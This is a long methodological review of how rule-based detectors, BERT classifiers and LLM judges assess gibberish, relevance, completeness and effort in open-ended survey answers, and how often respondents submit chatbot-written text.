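An and colleagues call an English text gibberish if the average log probability of its character pairs is below −4.0, which flags "asdf" but not "home". The threshold is lenient because, assuming natural logarithms, it corresponds to a typical pair probability of 1.8%, lower than the 3.7% chance of picking a given character at random from 26 letters and a space. Some gibberish also consists of ordinary pairs. "sadsadsadsadsadsadsad", another of the health agency's examples, contains only "sa", "ad" and "ds", which also occur in "said", "had" and "friends".

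### Dictionary words and exceptions

An and colleagues therefore also count an English text as gibberish if it contains a run of about ten vowels or ten consonants, or if fewer than 40% of its words are in a dictionary. The dictionary check flags the repeated "sad" and accepts "because i sdyaty jhome", where half of the words are real. But it also flags every one-word answer with a typo, such as "Safty", which a respondent gave as a reason for social distancing.

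It would also reject slang, so the detector makes exceptions for common terms such as "lol" and "haha", and for drawn-out words such as "soooo". The paper says that it keeps abbreviations and slang that "convey clear meaning", but does not explain how a program would determine this. For Korean, the researchers wrote a list of exceptions by hand, including "ㅋㅋㅋ", the usual way of typing laughter.

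The Korean version needed a separate design. It splits each syllable into its letters, uses a different threshold, and checks for complete syllables and recognisable word parts. A survey in a third language would also need its own version.

Another problem is that the English version deletes everything except the letters a to z and spaces before it calculates the letter-pair score. This leaves nothing of an answer such as "2020", which is a good response to a question about when the pandemic began. The paper does not say what the detector does with an empty text.

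### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns the difference from labelled examples. SANDS builds on BERT, a language model from Google that was released in 2018 and is tiny by current standards. The agency trained it further on 3,200 answers that people had sorted into the five categories. SANDS gives each new answer five scores, one for each category, that add up to 1. "sdfsdfa" gets 0.998 for gibberish. "idkkkkk", a spelling that a list of patterns could easily miss, gets 0.995 for uncertainty. "I am a cucumber" gets 0.80 for high-risk and 0.18 for valid.

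SANDS scores the answer without the question, which is one reason it has a high-risk category intended for human review. Its recall for nonresponse of all kinds ranged from 71% to 100% depending on the question. It was trained only on English, mostly on answers about health, and swapping two letters can cause it to misclassify an answer. The agency warns that it accepts "LGBTQ" but classes "LBGTQ" as gibberish, because BERT breaks unfamiliar words into fragments and changing the letter order changes the fragments.

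### An LLM asked for true or false

An LLM judge needs no patterns, thresholds or labelled answers. An and colleagues told gpt-4o-mini to reply "true" if a text was meaningful and "false" if it was not. They do not print this prompt with their others, so it is unclear whether it included instructions about slang, typing errors or "don't know" answers.

They compared it with the Markov model alone and with their full detector, which uses letter pairs and rules, on the 50 gibberish and 50 clean texts per language. For English, they added a publicly available BERT classifier. The published table is easy to misread because it mixes two kinds of average.

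The LLM's precision and recall are for gibberish only. It caught 43 of the 50 gibberish texts in English (recall 0.86) and 45 of 50 in Korean (0.90), with no false alarms in either language (precision 1.00). In all the other rows, recall is identical to accuracy, as happens when researchers average the recall for gibberish and for clean text and the two groups are the same size. Calculated that way, the LLM's English recall would be 0.93. A reader who compares the printed 0.86 with the BERT classifier's 0.89 would therefore wrongly conclude that the BERT classifier is more accurate overall.

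The raw counts can be rebuilt from the averages:

| Detector | English errors | Gibberish caught | Korean errors | Gibberish caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs and rules | 2 of 100 | 48 or 50 of 50 | 2 of 100 | 48 or 50 of 50 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 7 of 100 | 43 of 50 | 5 of 100 | 45 of 50 |
| BERT classifier | 11 of 100 | 39 or 50 of 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Markov model alone | 47 of 100 | 3 of 50 | 35 of 100 | 15 of 50 |

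Some cells have two values because the average over both groups is the same whether all the errors are missed gibberish or all are false alarms. The precision figures show that the errors were all of one kind, but not which kind. The paper says the Markov model missed many gibberish texts, so its errors were all misses. It also mentions the BERT classifier's high precision, which suggests that the classifier caught 39 gibberish texts and raised no false alarms.

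The Markov model is clearly inadequate by itself, since adding the full detector's dictionary and other rules cuts the English errors from 47 to 2.

The sample is too small to rank the full detector above the LLM. All the detectors judged the same texts, so the appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only the texts that one detector got right and the other got wrong. The paper does not report how many errors the detectors share, so the p-values here cover every possible overlap. In English, the full detector made 2 errors and the LLM made 7, which gives a p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the two were equally good) between 0.06 and 0.18. In Korean, the counts were 2 and 5, and the p-value is at least 0.25. The full detector does beat the BERT classifier, with a p-value of about 0.02 at most, but the difference between the LLM's 7 errors and BERT's 11 is not significant.

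The figures for the LLM alone are also imprecise. A recall of 43 out of 50 has a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 93%. The LLM flagged none of the 50 clean texts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber correct detections in a survey where 2% of answers are gibberish.

The full detector may also have had an advantage, because An and colleagues chose its thresholds by experiment and do not say whether they did this on texts outside the test set. If they used the test texts, the detector would probably make more than two errors per hundred new texts.

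### Newer evidence

A current model might well catch the seven English texts that gpt-4o-mini missed, but the closest published tests on survey gibberish use older or smaller models.

The most relevant warning comes from *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, to sort 5,072 German answers about why people take part in surveys. All three models did very badly on one of the 22 categories, "no reason", which covered "don't know" and fillers such as "xxx" and "???". GPT-4o gave no usable category for over 60% of these answers, even though the prompt told it to make its best guess.

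Von der Heyde and colleagues report that the models often treated answers such as "???" as if there had been no response, so GPT-4o probably did not mistake them for real reasons. The prompt ended with "Classify the following reason for participating", and "???" after that may look as if the researcher forgot to paste the answer. Training GPT-4o further on 4,048 labelled answers largely fixed the problem, leaving four of 1,024 test answers without a category. Putting the answer between clear markers and telling the model that it may be empty or meaningless might be a cheaper remedy, though the study did not test this. A script should count missing verdicts, because they may be concentrated among the gibberish answers it is meant to find.

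Olsen and Padó found the opposite tendency, with models calling too many sentences nonsense. They took 200 sentences that were odd but mostly grammatical from five research datasets and had 16 crowd workers and two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, rate them. The workers used the whole scale fairly evenly, while Llama's most common rating was 1 and Phi's was 2.

The models were not necessarily wrong, because the workers are a weak standard. The workers hardly agreed with one another (Kendall's tau of 0.16). They also rated each sentence alone and then with a context, which may have led them to imagine contexts for later sentences, while the models judged each sentence independently. Still, a judge that receives an answer without its question is in the same position as those models, and including the question in the prompt takes almost no effort.

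Stronger models have the knowledge needed for the finer distinctions. In Lupyan's experiment, participants rated GPT-5's nonsense sentences about as meaningless as those written by people, which suggests that the model can separate grammar from meaning. In *Spelling correction with large language models to reduce measurement error*, GPT-4o corrected 85% to 90% of the misspellings that human coders had found in answers about the American political parties. A model that can restore the intended words should be able to recognise "because i sdyaty jhome" as an answer, especially if the prompt tells it to ignore spelling.

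For an English survey with many thousands of answers, a detector built from rules and letter pairs is a reasonable first filter, because it costs almost nothing to run and did at least as well as the LLM in the only direct comparison. It should not delete one-word answers, numbers or slang without a second check, which an LLM can do. In a language without such a detector, an LLM is easier to start with, provided someone who reads the language checks a sample of both the flagged and the accepted answers.

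## Relevance and completeness: whether an answer addresses the question

A judge can usually recognise gibberish without seeing the question, but it needs the question, and often the reason for asking it, to decide whether a readable answer is useful. Researchers tend to call this usefulness "relevance", though the word covers several qualities, and an answer can have one without the others.

### Topic, purpose, parts and use

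An answer is on topic if it concerns the same subject as the question. It serves the question's purpose if it gives the kind of information requested, such as a reason in reply to a "why" question. It is complete if it covers every part of the question. It matters to the study if it helps answer the research question, which respondents may never see.

These invented exchanges, from interviews about how hospitals cope with drug shortages, show how the four can come apart:

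| Question | Answer | On topic | Serves the purpose | Covers all parts | Matters to the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do you do when a drug runs out, and who decides? | "Drugs run out all the time." | Yes | No | No | A little |
| What do you do when a drug runs out, and who decides? | "We switch to a substitute." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| How long have you worked here? | "Nine years." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
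| How long have you worked here? | "Long enough to remember rationing saline." | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A judge given only the question and the answer would keep "Nine years" but might reject the remark about saline, which the researchers would much prefer.

Whether an answer is relevant can depend on a single word in the question. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (Jacobsen, Cox et al., 2025), a chatbot interviewed 64 people about stress caused by technology, and the researchers scored the relevance of each reply by hand from 0 to 2. A reply lost marks if the chatbot asked how something happened and the participant only listed stressful technologies. "Why" questions drew less relevant replies than requests for a specific example. People may find it easier to recall an event than to explain one, but the scoring may also have been stricter for "why" questions. One author labelled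 most of the replies alone, so there are few second ratings to check this against.

### The two rubrics

An and colleagues score completeness separately, but their relevance rubric combines topic and purpose, which the paper calls "intent". The table gives some of the sample answers for each level:

| Score | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off topic or no real answer: "Get rich." (Can you describe your experience with this product?) | No meaningful answer: "That's private." |
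| 1 | On topic but misses the purpose: "The logo looks nice." (Why did you choose this brand?) | Mentions the topic without substance: "I like it" |
| 2 | Partly serves the purpose: "It was nice." (What made this experience special?) | Leaves out a part: "Inception." (What's your favorite movie and why?) |
| 3 | Mostly serves the purpose: "To reduce stress." (What was your goal in using this app?) | Covers all parts thinly: "Inception, it's cool." |
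| 4 | Fully serves the purpose: "It had a long-lasting scent and didn't irritate my skin." (Why did you like this product?) | Covers all parts with detail or reasons: "Inception, because I love mind-bending plots and the visuals were stunning." |

The score of 1 for "The logo looks nice" is hard to defend. According to the rubric, the answer does not explain the decision. But people often leave out "because" when they answer a "why" question, and most readers would take the logo to be the reason. The answer about the scent also has no "because", and it gets a 4. It differs mainly in being more detailed and in giving what seems a better reason to like a product. Under the rubric, the judge should ignore detail, and it is not the judge's job to assess whether a reason is good. A company would find it useful to learn that customers chose its brand for the logo.

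"To reduce stress" raises a similar doubt because it completely answers the question about the app but gets only a 3, a level at which "some details may be missing".

The completeness rubric also rewards detail, although An and colleagues say they left elaboration out of completeness and assessed it under effort. For a question about likes and dislikes, "I liked the packaging. Didn't like the smell." scores 3, while a reply that names two likes and explains the dislike scores 4, even though each reply covers both parts. A plain "yes" scores 1 for lack of elaboration, even if it directly answers a question that needed nothing more. A researcher who wants to know only whether respondents skipped a part should rewrite the top two levels, or ask the judge to list the parts of the question and mark each as answered or not.

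### Why similarity misses the purpose

Before LLM judges, a common way to automate relevance was to compare sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program then calculates the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the answer's vector a:

similarity = (q · a) / (‖q‖ × ‖a‖)

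The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This measure works well for finding paraphrases, but a good answer is not a paraphrase of the question. In reply to "Why did you choose this brand?", the answer "I chose this brand" nearly repeats the question and gives no reason. "My mother always bought it" gives a reason but shares hardly any meaning with the question. An embedding model tends to score the first answer higher, although a person would prefer the second.

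An and colleagues compared their judge, gpt-4o-mini, with two embedding models. For completeness, the strongest rival was simply the length of the answer, which Xu, van den Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Response Quality of Open-Ended Questions in a Demographic Web Survey*, describe as a common measure of quality. The table gives Spearman's rho with the human scores:

| | LLM judge | Best simple method | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
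|---|---|---|---|---|
| English relevance | 0.86 | 0.58 (embeddings) | 0.28 | 0.079 to 0.329 |
| Korean relevance | 0.60 | 0.55 (embeddings) | 0.05 | −0.082 to 0.195 |
| English completeness | 0.82 | 0.67 (length) | 0.15 | −0.010 to 0.087 |
| Korean completeness | 0.75 | 0.66 (length) | 0.09 | −0.003 to 0.211 |

In English, the judge is clearly better than embeddings at ranking answers by relevance. In Korean, the gap is small and its interval includes zero, so the data do not show that the judge is better.

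The human scores came from the expert in English and from crowd workers in Korean, so the gap between the languages does not show that the judge understands Korean much less well. When An and colleagues compared the judge with English-speaking crowd workers, its rho was 0.66 for relevance, not far above the 0.60 in Korean, and 0.74 for completeness, almost the same as in Korean. Most of the gap may therefore come from the different annotators, though the answers differed too.

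The prompt made a large difference. An and colleagues also ran two ready-made relevance checks from DeepEval, a toolkit for evaluating chatbots, on the same gpt-4o-mini. The better one reached a rho of 0.55 in English and 0.47 in Korean, slightly below the best embedding model in each language. DeepEval's completeness check reached 0.43 in English and 0.39 in Korean, which was worse than counting words. A general-purpose LLM metric may therefore not perform as well as an LLM judge with a rubric written for survey answers.

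### Completeness and length

Length is also a strong predictor of the human ratings, because answering two parts of a question takes more words than answering one. The rubric's preference for detail probably makes it a better predictor, if the human annotators shared that preference. But word count doesn't depend on the question, so it would always rank a long complaint about the hotel's car park above "Inception, it's cool".

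The English interval for completeness cannot be right as printed. The gap between the two correlations is 0.15, but the interval's upper limit is only 0.087, and a bootstrap interval should normally contain the gap measured in the sample. Kendall's tau has the same problem, with a gap of 0.21 and an interval from 0.044 to 0.153, so a single misprint is an unlikely explanation. A gap of 0.15 in 94 answers is unlikely to be chance if the correlations are correct, but the judge may be no better than a word count if the interval is correct instead.

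The Korean figures are at least consistent, and they suggest a modest advantage over length that a larger sample could confirm. The interval for rho just includes zero, while the interval for tau, 0.029 to 0.229, excludes it.

These correlations may also overstate how well the judge performs, because An and colleagues chose answers of widely varying quality, and very good answers are easy to rank above very bad ones. Answers in ordinary surveys can vary much less. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) had coders assess answers from a survey of 1,800 Americans. Relevance meant answering the question and staying on topic, and coders judged separately whether an answer gave reasons. On two questions, about the country's most important problem and the state of the economy, almost 100% of first answers were relevant. Reasons and specifics were missing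 somewhat more often. A relevance judge can still catch the rare irrelevant answer to questions like these, but a rank correlation would be a poor measure of how well it does so.

### Which answers reach the findings

An answer can be relevant and complete and still be of no use to the researcher. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023) warns that interviews can do well on conventional quality measures and still fall short as qualitative research. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) tested which measures predict whether a response will contribute to a study's findings. They collected 343 interview transcripts, containing 16,940 responses, from 14 research projects on subjects ranging from hospice care to Marine Corps education.

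The team took ten proposed measures of response quality from earlier research. A program calculated three of them: length, length relative to the interviewer's question, and average surprisal, which is higher when the words are rarer. GPT-5.4 scored the other seven from 1 to 3 using a rubric without sample answers, so it was a zero-shot judge in the strict sense. The team also gave it the previous exchange and a short description of the project.

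Two of the seven marks concern relevance, one to the question the interviewer had just asked and the other to the research question. For the second, the team wrote three to five research questions for each project, taking care not to include anything from the findings. GPT-5.4 scored each response against every research question, and the highest score counted.

To measure contribution, the team divided the results section of each published paper into segments. GPT-5.4 then rated from 1 to 5 how likely a response was to have contributed to each segment. A 3 meant that the response fitted the results but was vague, and a 5 that it appeared in them or was probably a main source. Again the highest score counted:

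contribution(e) = max over s of q(e, s)

where q(e, s) is the rating of response e against segment s. A response that supports one finding strongly therefore scores as high as one that supports several.

### Checking GPT-5.4 against people

Three of five graduate students with experience of analysing interviews rated each of 100 interview excerpts, taken from five of the projects, on the seven marks and the contribution to the findings, giving 2,400 ratings. Ivey and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the students agreed with one another, and how well GPT-5.4 agreed with the median of the three students' ratings.

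For relevance to the question asked, the students' alpha was 0.60 and GPT-5.4's was 0.76. This does not show that the model is better than a student, because only the model's figure measures agreement with a median. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how well one more student would have agreed with the group. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes correlations and averages, while Ivey and colleagues used alphas and medians.

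| | Students with one another | GPT-5.4 with the students' median | One more student with the group (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question asked | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Relevance to the research question | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Contribution to the findings | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Clarity | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

GPT-5.4 seems to have judged relevance to the question at least as well as another student would. It was probably somewhat worse on the other three measures, though still close enough to be useful. Ivey and colleagues say that it agreed with people as strongly as people agreed with each other, but this claim looks truer than it is because the comparison is not like for like.

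The team also balanced the excerpts so that each rating occurred about equally often, which made them easier to agree on than a random selection would have been. Alpha will probably be lower in ordinary interviews if nearly all responses answer the question, for the same reason that kappa falls when one label is rare.

### What predicted a contribution

Ivey and colleagues then used a linear mixed-effects model to predict each response's contribution from all ten marks at once. This is a regression that allows some participants and projects to have higher scores than others overall. Its standardised coefficients show how many standard deviations the contribution score rises when one mark rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same:

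| Mark | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the research question | 0.54 |
| Personal significance to the participant | 0.14 |
| Specificity | 0.06 |
| Length | 0.05 |
| Relevance to the question asked | 0.04 |
| Clarity | 0.00 |

Together, the ten marks accounted for about half of the variation in contribution. Relevance to the research question was by far the best predictor. Clarity did not predict contribution, although developers of interview chatbots often use it to evaluate their systems.

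A one-point rise in relevance to the research question went with 0.92 more points of contribution, compared with only 0.08 for relevance to the question asked. The standardised coefficient for relevance to the question asked is therefore small not mainly because that mark hardly varies, as would happen if nearly everyone answered the question put to them.

Much of this difference comes from how interviews work. Interviewers ask about people's backgrounds, make small talk and sort out practical matters, and participants can answer all of it directly without adding to the findings. Responses at the beginning and end of the interviews, where most of this happens, had the lowest contribution scores. The 0.08 is also the effect left after controlling for relevance to the research question. An answer that ignores the interviewer's question may often miss the research question too, and the regression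 then attributes the lower contribution score to missing the research question.

The finding is therefore no reason to stop checking whether survey answers address the question. Survey researchers usually choose each open question because the study needs the answer, so relevance to the question and relevance to the study should match more closely than they do in an interview. Being easier to read made no difference among interview responses that a transcriber could write down, but this doesn't mean that unintelligible answers are useful.

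### The same model on both sides

GPT-5.4 scored both the outcome and seven of the ten predictors. If it scores certain responses too low on every scale, its scores will be correlated even where human scores would not be, and this correlation will look like a real relationship in the regression.

Ivey and colleagues examined 40 of the cases where GPT-5.4 and the students disagreed most. In ten, the participant gave a short response, such as "mm-hmm" or "No. Not really.", and GPT-5.4 rated it lower than the students did on most measures. In 19, the participant used specialised language without explaining it, such as a Marine's reference to "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war).

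The best reply to this objection is that the students rated contribution too, and GPT-5.4's alpha of 0.76 with their median shows that its outcome scores broadly follow human judgment. But the objection is about whether the model's errors on contribution are correlated with its errors on relevance, and an alpha calculated separately for each measure can't show that.

However, a general dislike of short answers would not easily explain why one kind of relevance has a coefficient more than ten times as large as the other. Such a dislike should inflate the coefficients of several marks, and the model already includes length as a separate predictor.

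It is more worrying that the best predictor closely resembles the outcome. For both, GPT-5.4 compared a response with a text about the study's subject, and the highest score counted. Results sections also largely answer the research questions, so the predictor and the outcome were likely to be strongly related from the start. The coefficient of 0.54 probably overstates how much a researcher would learn from the relevance score before knowing the findings.

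The team's further checks do not rule out errors shared by the predictor and outcome scores. The coefficient for research-question relevance stayed between 0.49 and 0.54 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and with reworded prompts for GPT-5.4, but in each run the same model scored both the predictors and the outcome. After a statistical correction for measurement error, research-question relevance was still the strongest predictor, while relevance to the question asked was no longer significant (p = 0.064). That correction addresses only random errors. A better test would use one model to score the predictors and another to score the outcome. The 100 excerpts that the students rated would also allow a small regression without LLM scores.

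Researchers should be careful about using the contribution score to filter responses. Its rubric gives the lowest rating both to responses that contradict the published results and to those unrelated to them. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that the original researchers may have overlooked relevant material, which their measure would count as worthless. In a survey, a judge given the expected findings could remove answers that would have corrected them. It is safer to give the judge only the research question and to use the score to decide which answers to read first rather than to delete any.

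## Effort: what a text can show about the person who wrote it

A judge can assess relevance and completeness mostly from the question and the answer, but effort is a fact about the person who wrote the answer. Two people can type the same word, one after a minute of thought and the other without reading the question, and no judge could tell from the text which was which. An LLM judge that scores effort is scoring features of the text that often accompany it, so the score is useful only if those features and effort usually occur together.

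### Three definitions of low effort

Huang and colleagues (2012) defined insufficient effort responding as answering a survey with little motivation to follow the instructions, interpret the questions or give accurate answers, according to *Physical activity awareness and its relationship with motivation among college students*. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (Welz and Alfons, 2023) quotes Ward and Meade's 2023 definition of a related term, careless responding, which covers people who do not base their answer on the content of the question. They may not have read it, understood it or wanted to think about it.

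*The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* treats the two terms as names for the same behaviour, but their definitions can classify the same free-text answer differently. Someone who misunderstands a question and writes three thoughtful sentences about the wrong thing can count as careless under Ward and Meade's definition, but not under Huang's.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick described a milder problem, satisficing, in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Satisficing* lists four steps towards a good answer: interpreting the question, retrieving information from memory, forming a judgment and turning it into a response. People who satisfice take shortcuts. Weak satisficers search their memory incompletely or with a bias, and strong satisficers do not search it at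 all. Asked about a hotel stay, a weak satisficer might write "good" because breakfast came to mind, a strong one might write it without thinking about the hotel, and another guest might write it after weighing up the whole stay.

All three definitions concern motives or thoughts, which researchers cannot observe. Welz and Alfons describe three signs that researchers look for instead in surveys with rating scales: answers that are inconsistent with one another, answers that hardly vary, and answers given impossibly fast. Researchers need many answers from the same person to detect the first two signs, and a record of response times to detect the third. Many careless respondents begin a survey attentively and stop trying partway through, so one thoughtful answer is weak evidence of effort on later ones.

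### Five hard cases

A text does show its length, its detail, its fluency and how much of the question it covers. These invented answers to "Why did you stop using the app?" show how each can differ from effort:

| Answer | What the respondent did | What the text shows |
|---|---|---|
| "It drained my battery." | Tested several apps to find the cause | Short, exact, complete |
| "There are many reasons why someone might stop using an app, and for me it was a combination of different things." | Typed whatever filled the box | Long and fluent, with no information |
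| "App is eat battery, I install new three time, same." | Worked hard to write in a second language | Detailed but not fluent |
| "I just forgot about it." | Answered honestly and had nothing to add | Short, complete, little detail |
| "Frequent notifications disrupted my focus, and the battery usage made the app impractical for everyday use." | Pasted it from a chatbot | Fluent, detailed and complete |

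A low score may also be due to the question. Xu and colleagues gave respondents differently worded questions about their uncertainty over having children, and found that answer quality varied with both the wording and the respondent. The usual measures, length and response time, did not capture some of the effects of wording.

### The rubric from 0 to 7

The prompt by An and colleagues asks the LLM to rate "how much thought and detail the user put into the response". It then tells the LLM to base the rating on how informative and specific the answer is and how well it responds to the question. All three are properties of the text, so the rubric no longer measures thought directly. Its levels are:

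| Score | Description | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No meaningful response | "blah" |
| 1 | Vague or evasive | "I don't know" |
| 2 | Generic opinion | "Pretty good overall" |
| 3 | One element or impression | "Sick fries" |
| 4 | Two aspects, little explanation | "Decent food but small portions" |
| 5 | Several clear opinions with specific examples | "Tasty food, but nothing special." |
| 6 | Rich, with reasons | A sentence or two on the burger's smoky flavour, the fries, the decor and the price |
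| 7 | Several dimensions in depth | A short review of the food, the staff and the drive-in cinema |

The samples do not always fit the descriptions. "Decent food but small portions" is more specific than "Tasty food, but nothing special", yet it ranks one level lower. Another sample for level 5 praises crisp fries and a hot burger but calls the food too salty. In the paper's diagram of the method, almost the same sentence gets a 2 for effort. The diagram may only be a mock-up, but readers cannot tell from it what a 2 means.

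The rubric would give "It drained my battery", the first of the hard cases, a 3 because it has only one element. The pasted answer names two aspects and explains why each was a problem, so it should get at least a 4. "I just forgot about it" would score low, although more effort would not have produced a better answer. The rubric should work better for the other two cases. The long empty answer has nothing the rubric rewards, and no level mentions grammar, so the second-language writer should do well if the LLM follows the instructions. It may not always follow them, since An and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect stylistic preferences from the model's training.

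"Informativeness" would be a more accurate name for this score. It is still useful, for example for deciding when survey software should ask a follow-up question, but it is weak evidence that someone didn't try.

### What the LLM adds to a word count

The human annotators in the study rated effort as low, okay or good, and like the LLM, they had only the text. Their agreement with the LLM therefore shows that both responded to similar features of the answers. Length was a large part of this. The table shows how well the LLM's ratings and a simple count of tokens (roughly, words) match the expert's ratings in English and the crowd workers' in Korean.

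| | LLM judge | Token count | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Spearman's rho | 0.82 | 0.79 | −0.005 to 0.075 |
| English, Kendall's tau | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.033 to 0.124 |
| Korean, Spearman's rho | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.048 to 0.143 |
| Korean, Kendall's tau | 0.68 | 0.62 | −0.023 to 0.160 |

Only the interval for tau in English excludes zero, and the scales may explain part of that gap. The expert's ratings contained many ties, and tau-b, the usual tie-adjusted version of tau, is lower for a measure that separates answers the expert rated equally, as a token count nearly always does. If the expert used the three scores equally often, a count with no ties that never reversed the expert's order would reach a tau-b of only 0.82, while a judge that also never reversed it but used six scores equally often would reach 0.89. For rho, these ceilings are much closer, at 0.94 and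 0.96. The paper does not specify which version of tau it used, but the rho comparison is safer, and it does not establish that the LLM is better.

An and colleagues also report a rho of −0.06 between the number of nouns, adjectives and verbs and the expert's effort ratings. They attribute this to the short, informal style of the answers, but a processing error seems more likely. If the token count correlates with the ratings at 0.79, a second measure can only correlate with them at −0.06 if its correlation with the token count is below about 0.57. Longer answers normally contain more nouns, adjectives and verbs, so that correlation should be much higher.

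How much the LLM's scores could add to a token count depends on how closely the two correlate, which the paper does not report. If that correlation is 0.9, the best weighted combination of the two would correlate with the expert's scores at about 0.83, barely more than the LLM's scores alone. If it is 0.7, the combination would reach 0.87.

The LLM should be most useful for short, exact answers and long, empty ones, where a token count is misleading. Such answers were probably uncommon in the test set, because length predicted the expert's ratings well. A better test would collect many of them and check whether the LLM still agrees with the expert. Until then, a researcher who needs only a rough ranking by apparent effort can count words.

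### How common chatbot answers are

An and colleagues begin their paper with an example that shows the weakness of an effort score. A person who was asked how a hotel's lumpy beds had affected their stay wrote "made it hard to sleep". An LLM given the same question wrote several polished sentences expressing disappointment. The rubric would give the LLM's answer a higher score, even though the LLM has no experience of sleeping in a bed.

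Estimates of how often respondents submit such text range from about 1% to over 80%, largely because researchers have counted different things on different platforms. The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations that took place during a study. ChatGPT had answered a question or contributed materially to an answer in 1.00% of 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

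The 1% rate of ChatGPT assistance covers every kind of study, including those with no open questions. ChatGPT helped with free text in 57.5% of the assisted submissions, or about 0.6% of all submissions. If only one submission in ten had involved free text, the rate among those would be nearly 6%. Sehgal and colleagues also had no histories from other chatbots, although 76.5% of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who probably rely on it more than the average worker.

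Studies that record typing find higher rates in surveys with open questions. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed three Prolific studies from May to July 2025, with 928 participants. About 9% had pasted text or pressed too few keys to have typed their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found a rate of 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing site, in a five-minute survey about drones. Each group had only about 50 people, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

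People report more LLM use when the question covers their whole history on a platform. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants said they had used LLMs to help answer open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evident LLM involvement in up to 45% of submissions, but this is the highest figure from one laboratory's studies, so it does not establish a typical rate.

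AI agents, which can complete a whole survey without a person, still seem to be rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which a detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test the detector. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas real chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure. The study's lead author therefore suspects that the flagged responses came from older scripted bots. An LLM judge would probably catch those bots, but would give a capable agent high marks.

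### High quality and low attention

The keystroke study of 928 people shows most clearly that quality and attention don't always go together. The flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but they answered questionnaire scales less consistently. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant.

Xu and Malkin found a similar pattern. Flagged participants answered a question about data handling with a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the rest, and two raters found their answers more polished and detailed. But only 67.4% of the flagged participants passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though the leading chatbots could pass it. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used a chatbot for the open questions and clicked through the multiple-choice ones.

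Some of the difference in comprehension may come from the people each site attracts, because 41 of the 46 flagged participants were on Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the unflagged participants were on Prolific. The keystroke study does not have this problem because all its participants were on Prolific.

Someone who uses a chatbot may still have made an effort. The most common reason people gave for using one was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. That could easily be true of someone with a considered opinion who is writing in a second language. Flagged participants in the drone survey took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. A researcher may want to exclude chatbot users' answers even if they made an effort, because the words, and perhaps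 the opinions, are not their own.

### Recognising chatbot text

People are unreliable at spotting AI text. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, participants judged Japanese texts written by people and by seven LLMs. They did best on text by Claude 3.5, which 56.8% correctly attributed to an LLM. Only 31.5% recognised human text as human. The two raters in the drone survey did better, and paste and self-report data supported 80% of their suspicions. But they may have benefited from respondents not trying to disguise the text.

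Asking an LLM directly whether AI wrote a text can be worse. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked four OpenAI models, without giving examples, whether AI had written answers from seven surveys. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote those answers. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o attributed over 40% of them to AI. GPT-3.5-Turbo attributed an average of 6% to AI in those four surveys and 31% in the three later ones. The increase suggests that some later respondents used AI, but how many is uncertain because the model's false-alarm rate varied from 1% to 14% across the four older surveys.

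These are old models, but a newer test also gave poor results. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) compared human answers from before 2020 with three kinds of AI response: answers written from the question alone, polished versions of human answers, and whole surveys completed by an agent imitating a particular respondent. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. On answers written from the question alone, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, scored 0.45 to 0.49 with a zero-shot prompt. The best specialised detectors reached 0.79 to 0.93 on the same kind of answer, but averaged only 0.61 on the surveys completed by agents.

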